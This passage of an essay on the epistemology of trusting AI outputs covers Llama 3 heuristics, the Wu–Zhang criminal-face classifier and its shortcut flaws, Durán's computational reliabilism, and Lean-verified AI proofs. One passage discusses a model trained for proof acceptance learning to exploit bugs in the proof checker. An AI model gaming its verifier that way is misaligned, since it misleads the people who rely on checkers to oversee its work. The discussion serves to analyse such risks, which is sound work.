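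The comma model also depends on someone else's competence. Its answers on the original quizzes are right because the quiz author knows which numbers are prime and reveals this through the punctuation. Picking up the author's cues is a real skill as long as the same author writes the questions. When somebody who puts a comma in every long number asks about 7,387, the model's answer of "no" is no longer based on anyone's knowledge of primes.

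### Can many heuristics form one competence?

Sosa's definition doesn't limit how many parts a competence can have. People judge distance by combining cues that can each mislead, such as the difference between the two eyes' images, which objects overlap and how large objects look. An experienced doctor may see from a patient's colour, breathing and posture that something is seriously wrong, without being able to list the signs. If these are competences, combining many cues doesn't disqualify a model's ability from being one.

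Philosophers disagree about how reliable human heuristics are. Mark Alfano points to psychological findings that several common heuristics are unreliable. If so, and if knowledge has to come from intellectual virtue, people know much less than they think. Fairweather and Montemayor reply that heuristics can be more reliable than the traditional forms of inference, which people tend to misuse. Samuelson and Church take a middle position, arguing that heuristics can be reliable if people monitor them with slower, deliberate thought and intervene when necessary.

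The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known defender of simple rules, considers a heuristic rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, an idea known as ecological rationality. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, mentions a rule that predicts next week's flu-related visits to doctors from the latest figure alone. Such a rule should work well as long as the numbers change slowly. The paper also reports little evidence that complex models predict reoffending, or what will happen to children in fragile families, better than simple models that use only a few of the most important variables.

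This is good evidence that a rule can be useful without being right everywhere. It is weaker evidence for the bag of heuristics in Llama 3, because the successes here come from one rule or a few variables, while Llama 3 combines the output of many neurons. Having so many neurons involved is a reason to test how they perform together.

If the heuristics give the right answer throughout a range that someone can describe in advance, such as subtractions with numbers below 1,000, it makes sense to call them one competence. If they succeed only on scattered sums, the model has several small competences with gaps between them. Virtue epistemologists face the same choice with people when they decide whether a virtue is open-mindedness in general or something narrower, such as open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood. Zagzebski prefers the broader description but thinks evidence should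 settle the matter.

### Does it matter how few the principles are?

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on heuristics too. But they think people are distinctively able to override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They argue that this search for parsimony makes people's predictions robust and justifies a trust in them that a language model's mix of mechanisms can't justify.

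Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games. It keeps an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Towards the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on this record. The researchers suspect that simpler rules take less computation once few moves are left. A user who had seen only the middle of the game would misunderstand how the model chooses its last moves.

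The comma model is a problem for the argument if parsimony is supposed to matter in itself. It answers every question with a single principle, yet nobody should trust it outside the original quizzes. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the principle also has to be true. But then a model would earn trust because its principle is true, and it would matter less that there is only one.

Part of the trouble is that "parsimony" has two meanings. Dubova and colleagues point out that a theory can be parsimonious because it has few components or because it is compatible with few possible results. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only in the second sense.

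Simplicity improves predictions when the simplifying assumptions are right. If most untested drugs do nothing, it makes sense to start by assuming that a new one does nothing. But it would be a mistake to assume that aspirin, which has known effects on the body, has no side effects.

Very complex models can predict well too. Suppose someone fits curves to noisy points that come from a simple curve, a polynomial of degree 3. As the fitted curves become more complex, their predictions first get worse, because the curves follow the noise. With far more adjustable numbers than data points, the predictions can improve again, and even a polynomial of degree 1,000 can do well. This is called double descent. One likely explanation is that the fitting procedure tends to produce a smooth curve out of the many that fit the points. Climate scientists also forecast by combining dozens of models from different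 groups instead of choosing one.

Suppose two AI models are equally reliable on every question anyone will ever ask them, but one uses a single principle and the other a thousand rules. Someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to prefer the first, although a scientist who wants an explanation does. So simplicity seems to matter for trust in answers only as a sign of reliability.

Relying on a few principles can be a valuable sign that a model can be trusted on questions nobody has tested, because people can examine or prove a single principle, such as the rotation method for addition, much more easily than a thousand rules. Dubova and colleagues note that we don't yet know how well models with a large excess of adjustable parameters do in entirely new settings. But when someone can test a model in the new setting, the results should count for more than the number of principles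 it uses.

Beckmann and Queloz's argument is stronger on a separate point, the ability to override a bad heuristic. A person who notices that a rule of thumb is giving absurd results can stop using it. Beckmann and Queloz find only scattered signs of such self-monitoring inside language models. However, models that write out their reasoning often correct errors that researchers have inserted into it. A model that did this reliably would deserve more trust, however many heuristics it had.

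### Can an AI system be an expert?

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) uses virtue epistemology to argue that even very accurate AI systems aren't genuine experts, because expertise requires a kind of understanding they lack and intellectual abilities they don't manifest. The paper opposes the view that a system's high accuracy gives people a duty to rely on its predictions.

The best reply is to challenge the claim about understanding. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the small network that learned addition modulo 113 meets the main conditions that philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on facts about geometry, brings many sums under one principle and applies that principle to sums it has never seen. This suggests that AI systems can have at least some understanding, although Beckmann and Queloz don't offer it as a reply to *Experts or Authorities?*, and a network that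 can only add isn't an expert. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues likewise think that language models appear to have some understanding of language. If so, people need to investigate what a particular system understands about a particular subject, and can't settle the question for all AI systems at once.

A virtue reliabilist could also say that a stable ability to get things right is a competence, whether or not it amounts to expertise. Such an ability is enough for someone who wants to know whether 7,387 is prime, but it may not be enough for someone who wants to learn number theory, or who needs an adviser to notice that the standard method doesn't apply to an unusual problem.

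*Experts or Authorities?* proposes that a person and an AI system can together form a hybrid agent, which can be an expert even if the system alone can't. This is plausible for a radiologist who knows which scans the system tends to misread and overrules it on those. It is much less plausible for someone who accepts every output, because this person contributes no more than Morris did in Chicago and so can't supply the understanding that expertise requires if the system lacks it.

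## The classifier of criminal faces: what test accuracy leaves out

The comma model was only an example, but some published classifiers may work in much the same way. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defended a well-known one, a neural network that sorts photographs of men's faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal".

Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. The 1,126 photos of non-criminals came from the internet. Of the 730 photos from the police, 330 showed wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 in confidence. They cropped each photo to the face, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels. They trained the network on nine tenths of the photos and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until they had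 used every photo for testing.

The network sorted 89.51% of the test photos correctly. A program that labeled every man a non-criminal would have scored 61%. Wu and Zhang concluded that criminals' faces vary more than other people's and announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

### What 0.954 means

Wu and Zhang also reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.954. The network gives each photo a score for how strongly it points to "criminal", and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen photo of a criminal scores higher than a randomly chosen photo of a non-criminal. The network therefore ranks about 95 in 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, mistakes the AUC for the share of correct answers and concludes that the network was right about 95% of the time.

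The network labels a photo by comparing its score with a cut-off, which does not affect the AUC. Suppose every criminal scored between 0.3 and 0.4 and everyone else scored below 0.3. The AUC would be a perfect 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network would label nobody a criminal, and its accuracy on these photos would be 61%.

Neither figure is the share of flagged men who are criminals. Wu and Zhang calculated that share in their reply to critics, assuming that 0.36% of men are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag 320 of them. It would also flag 6,975 of the other 99,640, so only about 4.4% of the flagged men would be criminals. Wu and Zhang meant the calculation to calm fears about their work, and they oppose any practical use of it. Even 4.4% is a generous estimate, because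 the network would have to do as well on photos of other men as it did on the photos Wu and Zhang used.

### Smiles, hats and cameras

Wu and Zhang knew that people would doubt their result, so they labelled the same photos at random and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They argued that if the original score had come from memorising quirks of a small set of photos, the network should have separated the random groups too. They concluded that the two real groups must differ.

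The check gives good evidence that the two sets of photos differ, but it can't show how. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, imagine a data set in which all the criminals wear black hats and everyone else wears white ones. A network could score 100% using only the hats. It would also pass Wu and Zhang's check, because random labels would no longer match the hats and its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

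The real photos had no hats, but the network may have detected smiles. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study written for a course, points out that people usually choose photos for websites to make a good impression, which isn't true of police identity photos. Wu and Zhang had found that the criminals' upper lips were roughly a fifth more curved, and that the angle between the lines from the nose to the corners of the mouth was roughly a fifth smaller. More smiling among the non-criminals could explain both differences, because smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth.

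Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter differences such as whether a face is relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw relaxed faces where the critics saw smiles. This is a weak defence, since looking relaxed in a photo isn't a permanent feature of a face either. They also conceded that they couldn't control for social and economic status, and guessed that the network would have done worse if they had. They added visible noise to the photos to rule out that the network was recognising cameras. Accuracy fell to 77%, still well above guessing, but a smile would also still be visible through the noise.

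The smile explanation is a good guess rather than an experimental finding, since its proponents had seen only six of the original photos and some composite faces, and had no access to the network. But even if they are wrong about smiles, the study has the same problem, because all the photos of criminals came from the police and all the others from the internet. The network could have used any consistent difference between the two sources.

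Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish police mugshots from photos in a public collection, using 1,721 of each. It classified 95.86% of unseen photos correctly. When they then tested it on 689 photos from a third collection, it classified 63% as criminals, although they expected almost none of the people pictured to be convicted criminals.

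Similar shortcuts turn up in other research. One data set for recognising relatives contained pairs of faces cropped from the same photograph. A program that compared only the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces, beat several published methods. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that journals should reject any study in which the images for each label come from a different source. They think a more convincing test of criminal faces would use identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record.

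### Judging an algorithm from outside

A user who can't tell whether a network is relying on smiles faces a problem that philosophers call epistemic opacity. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the standard definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. Nobody can check every step of a large computation the way a mathematician can usually check each important step of a proof. Opacity also depends on the person. Wu and Zhang knew where their photos came from, but someone who saw only the network's classifications wouldn't know.

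In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán sets out two ways in which a person could still be justified in believing an algorithm's output:

- **By transparency:** someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it did reach it that way.
- **By reliability:** a reliable algorithmic system produced the output. Such a system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, and people have designed, coded and maintained it in line with various "reliability indicators".

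The second is computational reliabilism, Durán's adaptation of Goldman's theory to algorithms. Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, which is different from a good record. Nobody can observe this tendency directly, so people have to rely on the indicators, which Durán divides into three types.

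One type concerns technical performance, such as error rates, tests against real data and whether the same methods have worked before. Another concerns scientific practice, meaning whether the right experts helped build the system and whether its concepts fit established knowledge. The last type is social, in that other researchers debate the system's results, try to replicate them and compare them with what they already accept.

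Durán's main example is a system from the company BenevolentAI that identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The system used a search method with a good record and drew on biomedical knowledge of how diseases, genes and drugs are connected. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immune systems. The team largely accepted the warning and kept studying the drug, and further laboratory tests supported their proposal.

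### Why Durán rejects the face classifier

Wu and Zhang's network does well on some technical indicators, but Durán thinks nobody is justified in believing its verdicts, because its two categories have no connection to research on the psychology and social causes of crime, or to the laws that determine who is a criminal. He calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". He argues that high accuracy can't make up for this lack of connection, because developers can manufacture accuracy by choosing suitable data and settings. He adds that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well despite being badly wrong about how they move.

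The Ptolemy example doesn't support this conclusion. A medieval astronomer had good grounds for trusting Ptolemy's tables to predict where Mars would appear, even though the theory behind them was false. So the example counts against the "law of normality", which is a claim about how the world works, but not against trusting predictions from a method that predicts well.

Agreement with accepted theory can also be misleading. In the 19th century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso taught that criminals are born with distinctive faces. If his followers had owned Wu and Zhang's network, they could have said that it agreed with leading criminology. Durán accepts that indicators are provisional and that people may have to replace them, but a test on twins could have exposed the mistake even in Lombroso's time.

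Background knowledge is more useful as a reason for suspicion. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photos of the same person, taken before they think of committing a crime, after they decide to, after they do it, in prison and after release. It's hard to say which photos a classifier should label "criminal", since none of these events changes a face distinctively. Whether someone is a criminal can also depend on where they live, as with marijuana use in the United States. These are good reasons, even before any testing, to expect a face classifier to fail.

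But the simplest reason to reject this classifier is that there is no good evidence that it works on photos from other sources. A reliabilist can give this reason without mentioning criminology.

### Does the verdict depend on how the network worked?

Durán says the network bases its classifications solely on facial traits, such as the distance between the eyes. If his own verdict depends on this claim about how the network works, he is relying on the kind of transparency his theory is supposed to do without. The claim may also be false, since the network may have used facial expressions or traces of where the photos came from.

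His verdict can hold without this claim. Wu and Zhang's paper describes how they gathered their photos, and that description is enough to show that their test was bad. The Calling Bullshit case study stresses that it found the problem without going into the algorithm's details. Durán's definition allows such evidence because it refers to an "algorithmic system", which includes the people and practices around a program. In a 2025 preprint of *Beyond transparency*, the definition mentioned only an algorithm.

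However, the source of the photos matters only because of how the network might have used them. If we knew that it didn't use facial expressions, it wouldn't matter that one group smiled more. So computational reliabilists still have to consider how a network might be reaching its answers, even if they don't have to inspect its weights.

Durán also argues that transparency wouldn't have helped Wu and Zhang, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that computed it. That may be true when the aim is to support the output, but transparency can also give us reasons to doubt it. If researchers had switched off the parts of the network that respond to smiles and its accuracy had fallen sharply, they would have had a strong reason to stop trusting its classifications. In a note, Durán allows that a defender of transparency could make a similar point.

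### Rare errors, contested decisions and inexperienced users

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the theory. It has to explain how good testing or expert involvement makes a particular output credible. Judging whether an artefact is reliable may require knowing about its internal features. And people may be unable to tell where an opaque system's errors come from.

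A rocket failure that Durán discusses illustrates the first two problems. The guidance software of Ariane 5 reused parts that had worked on Ariane 4. On flight 501, the value for the rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the space reserved for it in the software. The rocket left its planned path and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The software's good record on Ariane 4 didn't carry over to a rocket that flew differently. To predict the failure, someone had to know how the program stored the speed.

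Humphreys argued that a single terrible error can undermine a system's reliability even if it barely changes the success rate. For example, a face recognition program with an excellent record might place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, where the missing indicator was formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a program does what it should. This is a fair diagnosis, but formal verification examines the program itself, so the reply seems to concede part of Alvarado's point about internal features.

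Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept reliabilism about beliefs. They think someone who relies on a well-trained classifier can be justified, just as an expert birdwatcher can be justified in identifying a flycatcher without being able to explain how they recognised it. But they deny that reliability is enough to justify a decision that seriously affects somebody's life. The person must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner with a high risk score, for instance, can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want human procedures around the model that allow such challenges.

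This seems right, and it would apply even to a face classifier that worked. The point limits what computational reliabilism can settle, but doesn't refute it. This is because Durán's definitions concern when to believe an output, and a person can be justified in believing something without being entitled to act on it.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán pays too little attention to the user. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Two people can therefore form beliefs from the same output, one by a reliable process and the other by an unreliable one. They also think the required success rate should rise with the harm a mistake could do. A false reading on the robot's radiation map, for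 example, could put the public and emergency workers in extreme danger.

Most users can't assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would test both the system and how people use it. Developers would have to give them a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems they expect. Durán has acknowledged that reliability depends on how people design, use and maintain an algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt say he hasn't worked out the consequences.

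Certification helps only if the certifiers look for the right things. A certificate based on the accuracy of Wu and Zhang's classifier and their test with random labels would have misled everyone who relied on it. A certifier with a list of where the photos came from could have found the flaw in minutes. This supports Schmidt and Blatt's conclusion that computational reliabilism can't avoid every demand for transparency.

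### Predicting where accuracy will fail

The face classifier could have reached 89.51% accuracy on the original photos through any of three shortcuts, and each would lead to different mistakes. If the network detects smiles, it will clear a smiling burglar and flag an honest man who looks stern. If it detects traces of where a photo came from, it may classify the same man differently when the picture comes from the police instead of his employer. If it detects signs of poverty, it will flag poor men who have done nothing wrong.

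Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing one thing at a time, for example photographing the same men with and without a smile. Wu and Zhang did something similar when they took four casual photos of each of ten male students in different surroundings. They report that the verdicts were consistent more than 83% of the time. But they meant to test the effects of lighting and head angle, not expression. If the classifiers were detecting a permanent feature of the face, even a few changed verdicts would need explaining.

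The same approach works for AI models that answer questions about medical images. Suppose a model gets 80% of multiple-choice questions about X-rays right, and still gets 65% right when a researcher removes the X-rays. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the model must be able to work out many of the answers from the wording of the questions. It may still use the X-rays when it has them, but the 80% is no longer good evidence that it can read them. If it mostly relies on the wording, it will tend to fail on patients whose X-rays show something that the question doesn't suggest.

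Some shortcuts stop working because people rely on them. Durán describes a network, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that estimated the risks for patients with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did have a lower risk statistically, probably because hospitals were giving them extra care, but doctors expect such a prediction to assume that all patients get the same care. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, they would lose the extra care and the predictions would become wrong. Nobody could foresee this from the network's accuracy alone, but it would be obvious to anyone who knew why the scores were low.

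## Machine-checked proofs: when the answer can be verified without the route

Nobody can tell whether the verdict "criminal" is right from the verdict alone, but some answers include everything a reader needs to check them. If a model gives 83 times 89 as proof that 7,387 isn't prime, anyone can do the multiplication. That confirms the answer whether the model found the factors systematically or guessed them at random. AI models have recently produced much more impressive answers of this kind.

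### Three inputs with the same output

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It is locally reversible if different nearby inputs never give the same output. The Jacobian conjecture said that a polynomial map that is locally reversible everywhere must be reversible altogether, so that even inputs far apart never give the same output. Mathematicians test for local reversibility by calculating a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which mustn't be zero anywhere.

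On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came from work with the AI model Claude Fable. The map turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is locally reversible. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

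Finding such a map is much harder. In the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that for a map of this size, well over a thousand terms in the determinant might have to cancel exactly. That is far more than the number of adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Checking the result took less than a day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

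### What a proof checker does

Most theorems have no such quick test. A proof that something holds in every case can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong step can invalidate it. Mathematicians therefore sometimes write formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes these as proofs checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

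Lean is the most popular program for checking proofs among mathematicians. A person or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or theorems that already have proofs. For example, a formal proof that 7,387 isn't prime could use the factors 83 and 89. The kernel could multiply them and compare the result with 7,387. If the proof used 83 and 88 instead, the kernel would reject it.

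The rest of Lean, and any AI model using it, can suggest steps by guesswork, because a bad suggestion fails the check. So mathematicians have to trust only the program that checks the proof, which is much smaller and has code they can read, rather than the huge, opaque system that found it.

### What people still have to trust

Small programs can have bugs too. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture, which had been written with help from AI. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. A week-old version of a separate checker had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug.

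Lean has since gained several more kernels. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), one of them comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the software that compiles the kernel. The developers therefore wrote another version in a different programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

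As long as a checker can make mistakes, the quality of the search still matters a little. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. If 1% of the proofs it receives are good, then out of a million proofs it accepts 10,000 good ones and about one bad one. If only one in a million is good, about half of the proofs it accepts are bad. Real checkers don't fail at random like this, because a bad proof gets through only if it hits a particular bug. But a model trained to get its proofs accepted might become good at hitting those bugs.

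In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws. He saw no sign that any had done so, and noted that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed retracting, but none with one had yet. Running a proof through several independent checkers makes the risk of such an exploit very small.

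Even a perfect kernel shows only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement means what they intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short Lean statement that appears to be the theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

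That slip is fairly harmless, since no correct checker will accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is worse. If the code accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these describe the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the general families. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because most mistakes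 in the definitions would have made it false. Some mismatches are easy to see. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

A certificate also doesn't show that the written version of a proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. Someone who studied only the written version of such a proof might learn a bad argument, even though the theorem is true.

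### The search and the proof

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is how they show it's right. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, so it doesn't matter that dreams are a bad guide to chemistry.

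The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture separates the two just as clearly. The conjecture bears on whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. After *T* looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the string, of degree at most 2*T*. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it, however long the string is. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, find the next influential one and continue until the polynomial hardly varies. It then knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to say "yes", without having needed exponentially more looks.

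According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system that ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. He didn't know how much the company's system had contributed and how much the model had, but neither reason depended on that.

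The model may have tried thousands of bad ideas over those three days and chosen between them using heuristics as crude as any in Llama 3, but none of this is in the proof. Any confidence the model had in the theorem might have been badly based, like Miss Not's verdict. But a mathematician who follows the proof bases their belief on the proof, and Aaronson based his on the certificate and the experts.

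This separation of discovery from justification is possible only because a proof contains its own justification. When the face classifier labels a man a criminal, it gives no argument that anyone could assess separately, so the only reason to believe the label would be that the process behind it is reliable.

### A proof nobody has read

The experts could read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, but some proofs are too long for that. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check.

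The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, they had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through all of it and see that it worked. Nobody could do this with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment, as they know results in physics, because their belief depends on evidence that the computer worked properly.

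Tymoczko compared relying on a computer in a proof to a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. Simon starts announcing results whose proofs he says are too long to write down, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought the two cases have the same form, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability isn't part of being a proof. People survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and if they can do that another way, it is still a proof. This seems right. Mathematicians who survey a long proof also depend on memory, notes and colleagues, all of which can fail. The four-colour theorem now also has a formal proof, so people can rely on a general proof checker that has been tested on many other theorems instead of Appel and Haken's own program.

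The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Mathematicians estimate that about one in nine numbers near 7,387 is prime, and the hypothesis limits how far the actual number of primes can stray from such estimates. In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Anthropic's models, which consisted of 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would fill 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

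The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. A human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day Alpöge released his. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So there was much better reason to believe Alpöge's proof, even though nobody had read it, than the draft that people could read.

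In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right about the appeal to authority for most people. Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nearly everyone has to take somebody's word for the result. But unlike the Martians, they are taking the word of people who ran a test that others can repeat. If Morris can learn the way to the Sears Tower from a stranger, that can be enough for knowledge.

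The three inputs with the same output prove that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but they don't explain why. Mathematicians later found an explanation, which Tao sets out. The map is a disguised version of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors *A*, *B* and *C* can be split as *A* times *BC*, *B* times *AC* or *C* times *AB*, so three different inputs give the same output. One step still relies on what Tao calls a miracle, for which he has no completely satisfying geometric explanation. This gap is no reason to doubt the counterexample, but filling it might help mathematicians find out whether similar maps exist elsewhere.

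Nobody had this kind of understanding of most of the results OpenAI released in October 2026. A day later, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled a problem that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist in the theory of computation, had worked on for many years. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she found much of the written version unclear and complained that it cited earlier work for no stated reason.

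### Good espresso from a bad machine

If a certificate settles whether a theorem is true, it's unclear what a reliable way of finding the certificate could add. Zagzebski raises the same problem for knowledge in general. A good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, if knowledge is just true belief from a reliable process, as simple reliabilists say, it seems no better than merely being right.

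Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Before a lottery draw, for example, a ticket with one chance in two of winning £100 is worth much more than a ticket with one chance in a million, but if both win, each is worth £100. Someone who can't check a model's answer is like someone holding a ticket before the draw, and has good reason to care how reliable the model is. With a machine-checked proof, they already know the answer is correct, as they would know a ticket had won after the draw.

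Goldman and Erik Olsson answered in 2009 that a reliable process makes future true beliefs more likely. *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) defends this answer, which is named for the two probabilities it compares. Suppose two models, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, have both just answered a question correctly. Over the next ten questions of the same kind, we can expect 9.5 correct answers from the first and 6 from the second. If the errors are independent, the first has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, and the second less than 1%.

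The correct answer alone is weak evidence about which model gave it. If we picked one of the two models at random, we would expect it to get a question right 77.5% of the time. After it gives one correct answer, we would expect it to get the next one right only about 81% of the time. How the model reached the answer could be much stronger evidence.

Goldman and Olsson's answer depends on four empirical assumptions, as Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*. Roughly, these are that similar problems come up again, the same method is available for them, people tend to reuse a method that has served them well, and a method that is reliable now stays reliable on similar problems. These assumptions are often true, but the last one can fail for AI, as it does when the comma model's perfectly reliable method stops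 being reliable because someone else writes the quiz.

The main objection is that the extra value of knowledge shouldn't depend on the future. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that the answer relies on regularities that might not have held, instead of on the nature of knowledge. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses one last patient on the day she retires. Her method won't bring her any more true diagnoses, but it still seems better that she knew what was wrong than that she guessed. Goldman and Olsson can reply that knowledge is usually more valuable and that people extend this judgement to the exceptions. But critics also point out that even in ordinary cases, the future true beliefs come from having a good method, and the present belief is at most a sign that more are on the way.

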